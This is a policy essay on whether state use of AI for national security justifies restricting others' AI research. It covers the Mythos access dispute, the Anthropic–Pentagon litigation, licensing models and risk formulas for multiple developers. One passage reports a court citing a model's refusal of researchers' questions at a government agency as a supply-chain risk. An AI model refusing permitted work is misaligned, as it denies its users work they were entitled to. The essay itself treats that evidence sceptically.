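# Does government use of AI for national security justify restricting research by others?

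## The argument and its terms

Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency, the United States' signals-intelligence service, was using Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview in April 2026 (*Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. By the end of the month the White House had told Anthropic that it opposed giving access to roughly 70 more companies and organisations, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

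That dispute was about who may use a finished model. Some people make a much stronger claim: AI is so dangerous that only a responsible developer, usually a government or a firm it trusts, should build the most capable systems, and the law should stop everyone else from building them or researching how. "Responsible developer" here means whoever its proponents trust to build these systems, whether or not that trust is deserved. "Exclusive development" means that the law allows only one developer, or a few approved ones, to build frontier models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made an early and unusually blunt version of the argument in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposed an international body that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Critics worry about how much power such a developer would hold, and some suspect that the people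 making the argument want the role for themselves.

### Frontier models and what it takes to train one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit used similar wording, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition. Some definitions compare a model's capability with that of other models, and some also consider its risk. Governments that set legal thresholds measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

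The choice matters a lot when a ban depends on it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposes the same limit. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and treats a model of that size as below the frontier. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore forbid quite a lot of development below the frontier.

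Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer first runs text through the model, and an algorithm changes the parameters to improve the model's prediction of the next fragment of text, or token. The developer then trains the model further on particular tasks, rewarding good answers. As a rule of thumb, the first stage takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the figure above.

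Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and developers make many training runs before the final one, according to *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that training cost $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that a frontier training programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2026, and single runs should pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend holds. Universities and small laboratories can't afford to experiment at that scale, according to *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026).

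Price already keeps nearly everyone from developing frontier models, but it does much less to keep them from researching the methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations that went into DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that inventing about half of them had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a high-end AI chip. Eight cost about $250,000 at the 2025 prices the paper gives. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones will fail takes far more chips.

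### Use, deployment, development and research

Arguments about restricting AI often slide between four activities:

- Use is giving a finished model work to do.
- Deployment is making a finished model available to users, either as a hosted service or as an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it.
- Development is training a new model.
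- Research is investigating the methods behind models, together with publishing and teaching the results.

A rule can restrict any of these without restricting the others. Anthropic restricts use when it refuses to let customers use its models for mass surveillance or to develop fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes. That refusal doesn't hinder anyone who wants to train a rival model. Anthropic restricted the deployment of Mythos by letting chosen organisations, but not the public, use the finished model.

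The draft treaty is the clearest example of restricting development. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP everywhere but let existing models stay in service. Its drafters recognized that research would undo the cap if it were left unrestricted. By their figures, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so after five years a run at the legal limit could match one that today needs 243 (3^5) times as much compute. They therefore added a separate article that restricts research, including funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited kinds. Scher explains that under this article, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could keep serving their existing models.

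A research restriction is a rule that stops people from investigating, training or publishing. An access restriction is a rule or company decision that limits who may use a finished model. American policy partly follows this distinction. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The clause does not mention research into methods.

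An access restriction can stop research on a particular frontier model even if it doesn't forbid research, because researchers need to run the model to study how it behaves.

### Forms of restriction and possible holders

Unlike a ban, which forbids an activity outright, a licence permits it to anyone who first satisfies a regulator. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers three American models for licensing AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then its manufacture, the Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from preclinical work to monitoring after sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one approval to build a reactor and another to run it.

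Classification makes the knowledge itself an official secret. The usual precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which governs sensitive nuclear research in the United States. Pre-publication review is milder because researchers can do their work, and a reviewer then decides what they may publish.

An export control is a legal requirement to hold a licence before giving listed technology to foreign persons, in some cases including those inside the country. Governments mostly apply it to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or harmful applications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic switched both off for every customer to ensure compliance. That order restricted use of the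 models. Export rules have also restricted research, as in the 1990s, when US rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption algorithm.

The remaining form is public ownership, where the state builds the technology itself. This does not by itself exclude anyone, since a state laboratory can work alongside private ones. It becomes exclusive development only if the state also bans everyone else, or requires licenses and refuses them to all other applicants.

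Few people openly propose giving the exclusive right to a single firm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributed that view to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2025, but Amodei denies holding it. Another possibility is a handful of licensed firms. The investor Marc Andreessen says officials described such a plan to him, with "a small number of large companies" under complete government control. His account appears in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. It is disputed, and is evidence only of what he claims to have heard.

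A state could also hold the right through a centralised project, the only one allowed to train frontier models within a country or alliance. The research group Forethought examined that option for the United States and its allies in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work. The holder could also be international, as with MAGIC, though someone must still decide which countries belong. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project turns into a world government, and argues that this favours a coalition of democracies, under explicitly temporary arrangements, over either one government or all countries together.

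### The six premises

Laid out in full, the argument for exclusive development runs like this:

1. The technology's danger and the state's need for it give a reason to restrict others.
2. Fewer developers means less danger.
3. The chosen developer is responsible.
4. Exclusive development does less harm than it prevents.
5. The restriction can in fact keep others out.
6. The state may fairly exempt itself.

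Therefore the law should reserve frontier models for the chosen developer and forbid everyone else to develop them or research how.

The conclusion needs every premise on the list, but advocates seldom defend them all. Hausenloy and colleagues, for instance, say they leave aside whether a global moratorium is politically feasible, which is a large part of premise 5.

Without premise 1, nothing justifies a restriction. The state's need for a technology would not be enough alone, because the state can buy or build what it needs without stopping anyone else from doing the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June executive order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector, and the case for keeping others away depends on both.

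Premise 2 is that the danger depends on the number of developers, which could be false even if AI is very dangerous. Forethought notes that merging the Western projects would end the race between them but might lead China to speed up.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because it sounds like an implementation detail. Scher and colleagues share the fear behind premise 1 and also want research restricted, but they believe that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Their treaty therefore bars everyone, including governments, from training above the threshold. Someone who fears AI and trusts no developer should want a halt for everyone, so justifying exclusive development requires a positive case for a particular developer.

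Premise 4 depends heavily on the alternative to exclusive development. Exclusive development may look attractive compared with an unregulated race, but Forethought compares it with several projects under decent regulation and very tentatively guesses that centralising is worse on balance because it concentrates power. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single secure facility.

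If premise 5 is false, the rule stops only the developers who obey the law. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which favours prohibiting superintelligence, notes that a developer can generally avoid a local ban by moving.

The argument includes premise 6 because the danger is a reason against anyone building the technology, including a government. A state exemption is a clause or practice that frees a government's own military or security work from rules that bind others, and it needs its own justification. The premise carries less weight when the exemption is held by an international body whose members give up their separate programmes, though that body would still be exempt from the moratorium it exists to uphold.

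Strong confidence in the danger does not justify equal confidence in the conclusion, because the argument needs all six premises to be true. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. This illustrative figure is probably too low, because the premises are related. For example, if the developer is truly responsible, premises 2 and 4 are also more likely to be true.

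Weaker conclusions need fewer and weaker premises. The case for licensing requires the danger in premise 1 and modest versions of premises 4 and 5, namely that the licence does more good than harm and that inspectors can find unlicensed training. It does not depend on fewer developers being safer. Nobody has to pick a trustworthy developer in advance, because each applicant must make its own case, and a government agency can apply on the same terms as anyone else. A licensing regime can drift towards exclusive development if its conditions are so costly that only one or two firms meet them, but that would be a fault in the regime rather than its purpose.

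United States law also treats the two kinds of restriction differently. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a well-drafted approval system for releasing models. They expect classifying AI research to face far more legal difficulty, because the Constitution's protection of speech makes such a rule presumptively invalid unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Restricting access to a model requires still weaker premises. The model has to be dangerous in some hands, and limiting access has to do more good than harm, but neither condition implies anything about who else may train or study their own models. A small part of premise 3 still applies, because someone must choose who gets access. Premise 5 becomes the narrower claim that a company can guard its own product, which it may not be able to do. Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group of unauthorised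 users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

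## How government use could give a reason to restrict others

The state's need for AI is not enough to support premise 1. Armies depend on antibiotics, but no government treats its own use of them as a reason to stop universities from studying them. To justify restricting other people's research, someone has to show that the research would damage something the state may rightly protect.

Government use of AI could give roughly four reasons to restrict research by others, and they justify quite different rules. That research might create threats, erode the state's advantage over its rivals, use up scarce supplies such as computing power, or let private owners set terms on what the state does.

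### What each reason would justify

Suppose a laboratory learns how to train a model that can attack power grids. It might publish the method, have the model's parameters stolen, or sell the model to a careless customer. The threat supports restricting research if publishing the method is enough to put the grid at risk, but restricting access is enough if the risk arises only when the wrong person runs the finished model. Whether the government uses AI hardly matters in either case, because a government that didn't use it would have the same reason to protect its grid.

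The state's own use matters much more to the argument from advantage. An army with better AI than its enemy loses that advantage when the enemy catches up, and published research helps the enemy do that. This can also support restricting research, but mainly by limiting what foreigners may learn. Export controls suit that purpose, and the June 2026 order on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models took that form. The argument is a poor reason to ban domestic research, because the state's advantage comes partly from the firms a ban would shut down. At the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a defence official told Axios that the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good". The argument would justify stopping domestic developers only if they leaked so much that the enemy gained more from their work than the state did.

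Computing power is scarce enough that the government and a private laboratory may want the same chips. A film studio rendering special effects would compete for them too, so the conflict is over who gets the chips first, whatever each buyer uses them for. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the US government move its orders ahead of other customers'. A severe shortage might justify a temporary cap on other people's large training runs, but it couldn't justify a ban on publishing or on experiments that need only eight chips. The reason for a cap would also disappear once suppliers built more capacity.

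Private owners can also attach conditions to what they sell, so a government's supplier may forbid something the law allows. This is a contract problem, and the government can bargain, build its own model or buy from another developer. Restricting other people's research would make the problem worse by leaving fewer developers to buy from. The exception is an owner so powerful that the state can no longer overrule it, and in 2026 several writers argued that AI companies were becoming that powerful.

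### The monopoly on force

The German sociologist Max Weber, in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A citizen may still defend herself and a guard may throw out a trespasser, but on Weber's account they have that right only because the state grants it.

Two commentators applied a similar idea to the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic in March 2026, without naming Weber. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, started from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Taking the comparison literally, Thompson argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every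 incentive to destroy it. He concluded that if AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, the government has an interest in what Anthropic "is allowed to do period", not only in what it lets the government do. In his view, Anthropic could either accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

Noah Smith argued explicitly in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a state must hold a monopoly on force, because a state that a private militia can defeat cannot make laws or protect anyone. Many people in the industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon. A company that insists on full control of it is therefore in effect asking to own nuclear weapons. Smith concluded that any state will try to seize control of frontier AI once it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

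Both arguments depend on AI becoming that powerful, and Thompson concedes that current models are "obviously not yet" a rival to the US military. Much of both arguments is also prediction. A state may well seize a company that threatens its power, but it doesn't follow that it should. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the moral argument in a post that Thompson quotes. He said that voters can remove the officials who command the military but not corporate executives. This is a good reason for elected officials to decide how the military fights, but it doesn't imply that a university shouldn't train a large model.

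Thompson opposes exclusive development. He argues against entrusting AI to "a limited number of responsible stewards" because other people have massive incentives to build it. He also argues that AI will be the best defence against AI, and that open-weight models therefore make everyone safer. He wants a company that sells to the military to obey the government, but this is compatible with any number of companies developing AI. Smith is closer to wanting a restriction on others, but he complains about the public having AI agents without licences or monitoring, so the restriction would be on access rather than research.

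Other technologies with military uses show how far a state's monopoly on force usually extends:

- Private firms design and build tanks, and the state controls who may own and use them. Smith writes that Americans cannot own a tank with a working main gun. Federal law is slightly looser, since it allows a civilian to own one after registering the gun and getting approval, but the control still falls on possession.
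- American laboratories must register before they hold any of the most dangerous pathogens, and the FBI screens the staff who handle them. Universities still study them. The World Health Organization permits only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep live smallpox virus, which is about as close to exclusive development as any of these examples comes. But both countries have formally renounced biological weapons (the Soviet Union secretly broke its promise), so the restriction rests on the threat and owes nothing to the military's need for smallpox.
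- The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS and guides weapons with it. Until 2000 it deliberately degraded the signal that civilians received, and it still keeps an encrypted signal for itself. These are access restrictions. Russia, China and the European Union all went on to build systems of their own.
- The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. Washington later required export licences for fast computers and had to keep raising the speed limit as ordinary machines overtook it. It never reserved computer research for itself.

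In three of these four cases, the military uses the technology heavily and research on it is open. The exception is smallpox, which has almost no ordinary use and could kill millions of people if it escaped. How far premise 1 extends to AI therefore depends a lot on whether a frontier model is more like smallpox or a computer.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that changed the world over decades as people found applications and organisations slowly reorganised around them. On this view, there is no single moment when a laboratory acquires a superweapon, because its capabilities have little effect until people build them into working systems.

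Narayanan and Kapoor argue against keeping AI from others, which they call non-proliferation, partly because a harmful request to a model often looks just like a harmless one. A phishing email and a marketing email may contain the same sentences, so phishing is better stopped by email filters and browsers, which work no matter who wrote the message. They also argue that restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that if only a few firms may build AI, everyone depends on the same few systems, so one flaw or theft affects everyone. They recommend resilience instead, meaning that society prepares to absorb and repair harm through many independent defences. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders can run the same tools as attackers and fix their own software first.

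The military's use of generative AI gives this view some support. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) lists US Defense Department uses such as finance, human resources, logistics and legal analysis, and finds both Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response somewhat performative in light of these uses. A need for help with administrative work such as payroll seems unlikely to justify restricting anyone's research.

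However, Mythos is a serious problem for the resilience argument. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across every major operating system and web browser. It succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

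The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience is a good goal, but defenders need a head start to reach it. A model may find a flaw in hours, while a hospital or a water company may take months to install the repair. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can use it throughout those months. The only way to give defenders a head start is to keep the model from other people for a while.

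The thousands of real flaws Mythos found in widely used software are strong evidence that a laboratory capability can matter before society adapts to it, although critics have accused Anthropic of overhyping the model, and performance in a simulated network isn't the same as performance against defenders who fight back. The flaws justify delaying access but not restricting research, because defenders benefit only if they can use the model, and they may need other researchers to work out what it does and how to stop it. Anyone using Mythos to argue for exclusive development would also have to show premise 2, that a second developer with an equally capable model, released just as cautiously, makes the world more dangerous.

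### The dispute over access to Mythos

Anthropic first shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Later reports said that about 50 organisations had access, rather than 40, so the expansion that the White House opposed in April 2026 would have brought the total to about 120.

An AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, gives two reasons for the White House's objection, both from the Wall Street Journal. Officials worried about security, and also that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without hindering the government's own use, including the NSA's. White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White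 House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The reporting relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The White House therefore cited threats and scarce supply. Anthropic had also cited threats when it withheld the model from the public. The two sides agreed that Mythos was dangerous but disagreed about how 70 more users would affect the danger. More organisations with access can repair more flaws, but they also give intruders more places to get in. The break-in by unauthorised users made the White House's concern about intruders reasonable.

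The computing-power objection may have been correct about April, but it is weaker as a general principle. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. A contract that reserved capacity for the government would have met the concern without giving the White House a say over Anthropic's other customers. The Next Web's suggestion that the government was trying to monopolise the model's abilities seems too strong, because none of these reports describes an attempt to take the model away from the 50 or so organisations that already had it. Nor do they mention any objection to OpenAI, Google or a university researching how to build a similar model.

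The Pentagon treated the Mythos question separately from its dispute with Anthropic. In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the model "a separate national security moment," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That quarrel was about the terms of use for Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The military's version of the usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce those limits technically or directly see how the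 department used the model. While the limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

In the autumn of 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it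 a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* pointed out at the time that these threats are hard to reconcile. One implies that the product is a danger contractors must remove, while the other implies that the country cannot do without it. The threats make more sense as two ways of forcing the company to accept the government's terms.

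More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then went far beyond changing suppliers, declaring that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. Thompson noted that Anthropic depends on cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts, so strict enforcement would have cut it off from the machines it uses to train its models. He also thought Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority. A dispute over contract terms had nearly become a restriction on development, though no one had argued that Anthropic's research was dangerous.

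In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier defended part of the Pentagon's position. He argued that the military buys tanks and hand grenades without ethical guard rails and can reasonably want AI on the same terms. But he regarded the dispute as ordinary bargaining, in which the company may refuse and the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, observed in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that military suppliers already impose limits; a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is fairly similar, since it rests on a judgment about what current models can do reliably. Its limit on surveillance looks more like a policy choice, because Amodei objected to some surveillance that he acknowledged was legal.

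The department based its designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but her order still allowed the department to stop using Claude and switch to another provider (Lin 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that the designation was unlawful under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

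The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The outcomes differ largely because the statutes are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority decided that this includes a supplier with no hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

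The majority accepted the department's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people could die as a result. Its evidence was that the model had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Lin describes what appears to be the same refusal, and says that the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The judges' worry at the hearing in May that AI is unpredictable applies equally to AI from the vendors the Pentagon prefers.

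The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin had found retaliation, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the Washington court attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found no causal connection to Anthropic's public statements. Both rulings remain in force, so Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the first designation, but the department can still exclude it under the second.

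On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Michael said the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, because its terms of service would not let the department's suppliers use Claude to develop weapons.

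So the Pentagon relied almost entirely on the objection to private owners setting terms. Its supporters made the same objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses. Anthropic didn't need any of the four reasons for its defence. It argued that Claude was unsuited to two uses, that the government could buy from someone else, and that the Constitution protected the company's right to say so.

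The government had other suppliers. OpenAI and Google both agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for "all lawful purposes" in classified settings, according to Axios, though both say their deals respect Anthropic's two limits. If only Anthropic had been permitted to build frontier models, Hegseth could not have mentioned other vendors. A government that wants to avoid a supplier's conditions has good reason to keep several suppliers in business, or to build its own model alongside theirs.

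## Whether fewer developers means less danger

A government that keeps several AI suppliers in business also keeps several organisations training frontier models. Premise 2 is that this is more dangerous than leaving the work to one of them. People usually defend this premise by saying that each extra developer might make a terrible mistake, or that competing developers have a reason to hurry. Researchers have modelled both ideas mathematically, and the results depend a lot on the assumptions used.

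### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting and said they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this as an example of a general problem. In their model, n people all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a certain step alone. Each person's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error, and each goes ahead if their estimate is positive.

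Suppose the step is in fact harmful. A person takes it only if her error is large enough to make it look good, and p is the probability of that. She holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n people hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that at least one person takes the step by mistake approaches certainty as n grows, even if p is small. In one of the paper's examples, the step has a value of −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so p is about 16 per cent. The chance of a mistake is then about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the step is taken whenever the most optimistic person favours it.

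With AI, the harmful step might be training a model above some level of capability or publishing its parameters. But the unilateralist's curse does not fit well as an argument for exclusive development, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it. On that assumption, if training a certain model is a mistake, it is a mistake for the responsible developer too. Anyone who thinks the right developer could train it safely is relying on premise 3.

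Leaving the decision to one person removes the bias towards action. The paper's deliberately silly version is a rule that only the tallest person may decide. However, this doesn't protect against that person's own errors, and in the example she would still take the harmful step 16 per cent of the time. If five people followed a majority vote, they would take it only about 3 per cent of the time, because at least three would have to be wrong together. But a vote needs several competent judges, and a research restriction would leave fewer people who know enough to judge.

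People can also reduce the problem by being more cautious when they know that others could act. Under the paper's assumptions about how good and bad steps are distributed, each of four people should go ahead only if her estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. In the example, that cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent without anyone giving up the right to act. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause applied to everyone, so nobody had to choose a laboratory to trust, and it held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming.

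Choosing one of the existing developers may pose a subtler problem. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that some people can't take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. If that has happened with frontier models, a government choosing among the companies able to train them is choosing from a group that was already optimistic about building them.

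The curse can also work in reverse when a good outcome needs everyone's cooperation, because one mistaken person can prevent it. A voluntary pause among five developers fails if one refuses. An international consortium that gave every member a veto would tend to block worthwhile projects.

Bostrom and colleagues also take seriously the objection that people who act alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past institutions may have suppressed dissent so strongly that the unilateralist's curse was a useful corrective. On that view, how much the curse matters in AI depends on whether researchers are currently too willing or too reluctant to act alone.

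### Five developers or one

The same formula applies to accidents. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent.

A single developer is therefore safer only if its total risk is below 9.6 per cent a year, including the risk that the developer, or the government controlling it, abuses its power. If its accident risk stays at 2 per cent, other dangers can add roughly 7.6 percentage points before it becomes as dangerous as the five developers. Over ten years, the five would have a 64 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 18 per cent for a single developer whose only risk was accidents.

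Now suppose the failures are fully correlated because all five developers use a method with the same hidden flaw. In a given year, either they all fail or none does, so the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent, the same as with one developer. A single developer that adds any danger of its own is therefore worse than the five.

The risks from different developers are probably partly shared and partly independent. If five developers share a flaw that carries a 1 per cent risk, and each adds a separate 1 per cent risk from its own mistakes, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9 per cent.

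Shared methods make developers' failures more correlated. Frontier developers train similar kinds of neural network on much of the same internet text, then reward the answers that people or other models prefer. If this process tends to produce a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, it will probably do so at all five companies. Their researchers also read the same papers and move between companies. Carelessness about security, or a manager's decision to ignore a warning, is more likely to be confined to one company.

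Correlation also weakens an argument for having many developers. Some supporters hope that well-behaved AI systems could help contain a bad one, but they couldn't if all the systems had the same flaw. Similarity may make each developer less careful too, which might raise the 2 per cent in the example. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that as companies' technologies become more alike, the companies are more likely to release AI too early in order to gain the advantage of being first.

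The total risk in the formula also depends on the number of risky steps, not the number of organisations. If a single project took over the chips and staff of five companies and trained five models a year, each with an independent 2 per cent risk, the total risk for the year would still be 9.6 per cent. Merging developers reduces the risk only if the merged project takes fewer risky steps or takes them more carefully.

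### *Racing to the Precipice*

Competition is a reason to expect that it would be more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.
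- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

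Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth e × s, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team gains e when that success is its own. The cost is ε of extra disaster risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

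e × s/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

Safety cannot go above 1, so the teams take every precaution when µ is at least e × n. When µ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 per cent.

In this version, the number of teams always appears multiplied by enmity, so halving enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams would choose complete safety and five would have a 60 per cent chance of disaster instead of 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams, but they also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, none of which requires anyone to stop.

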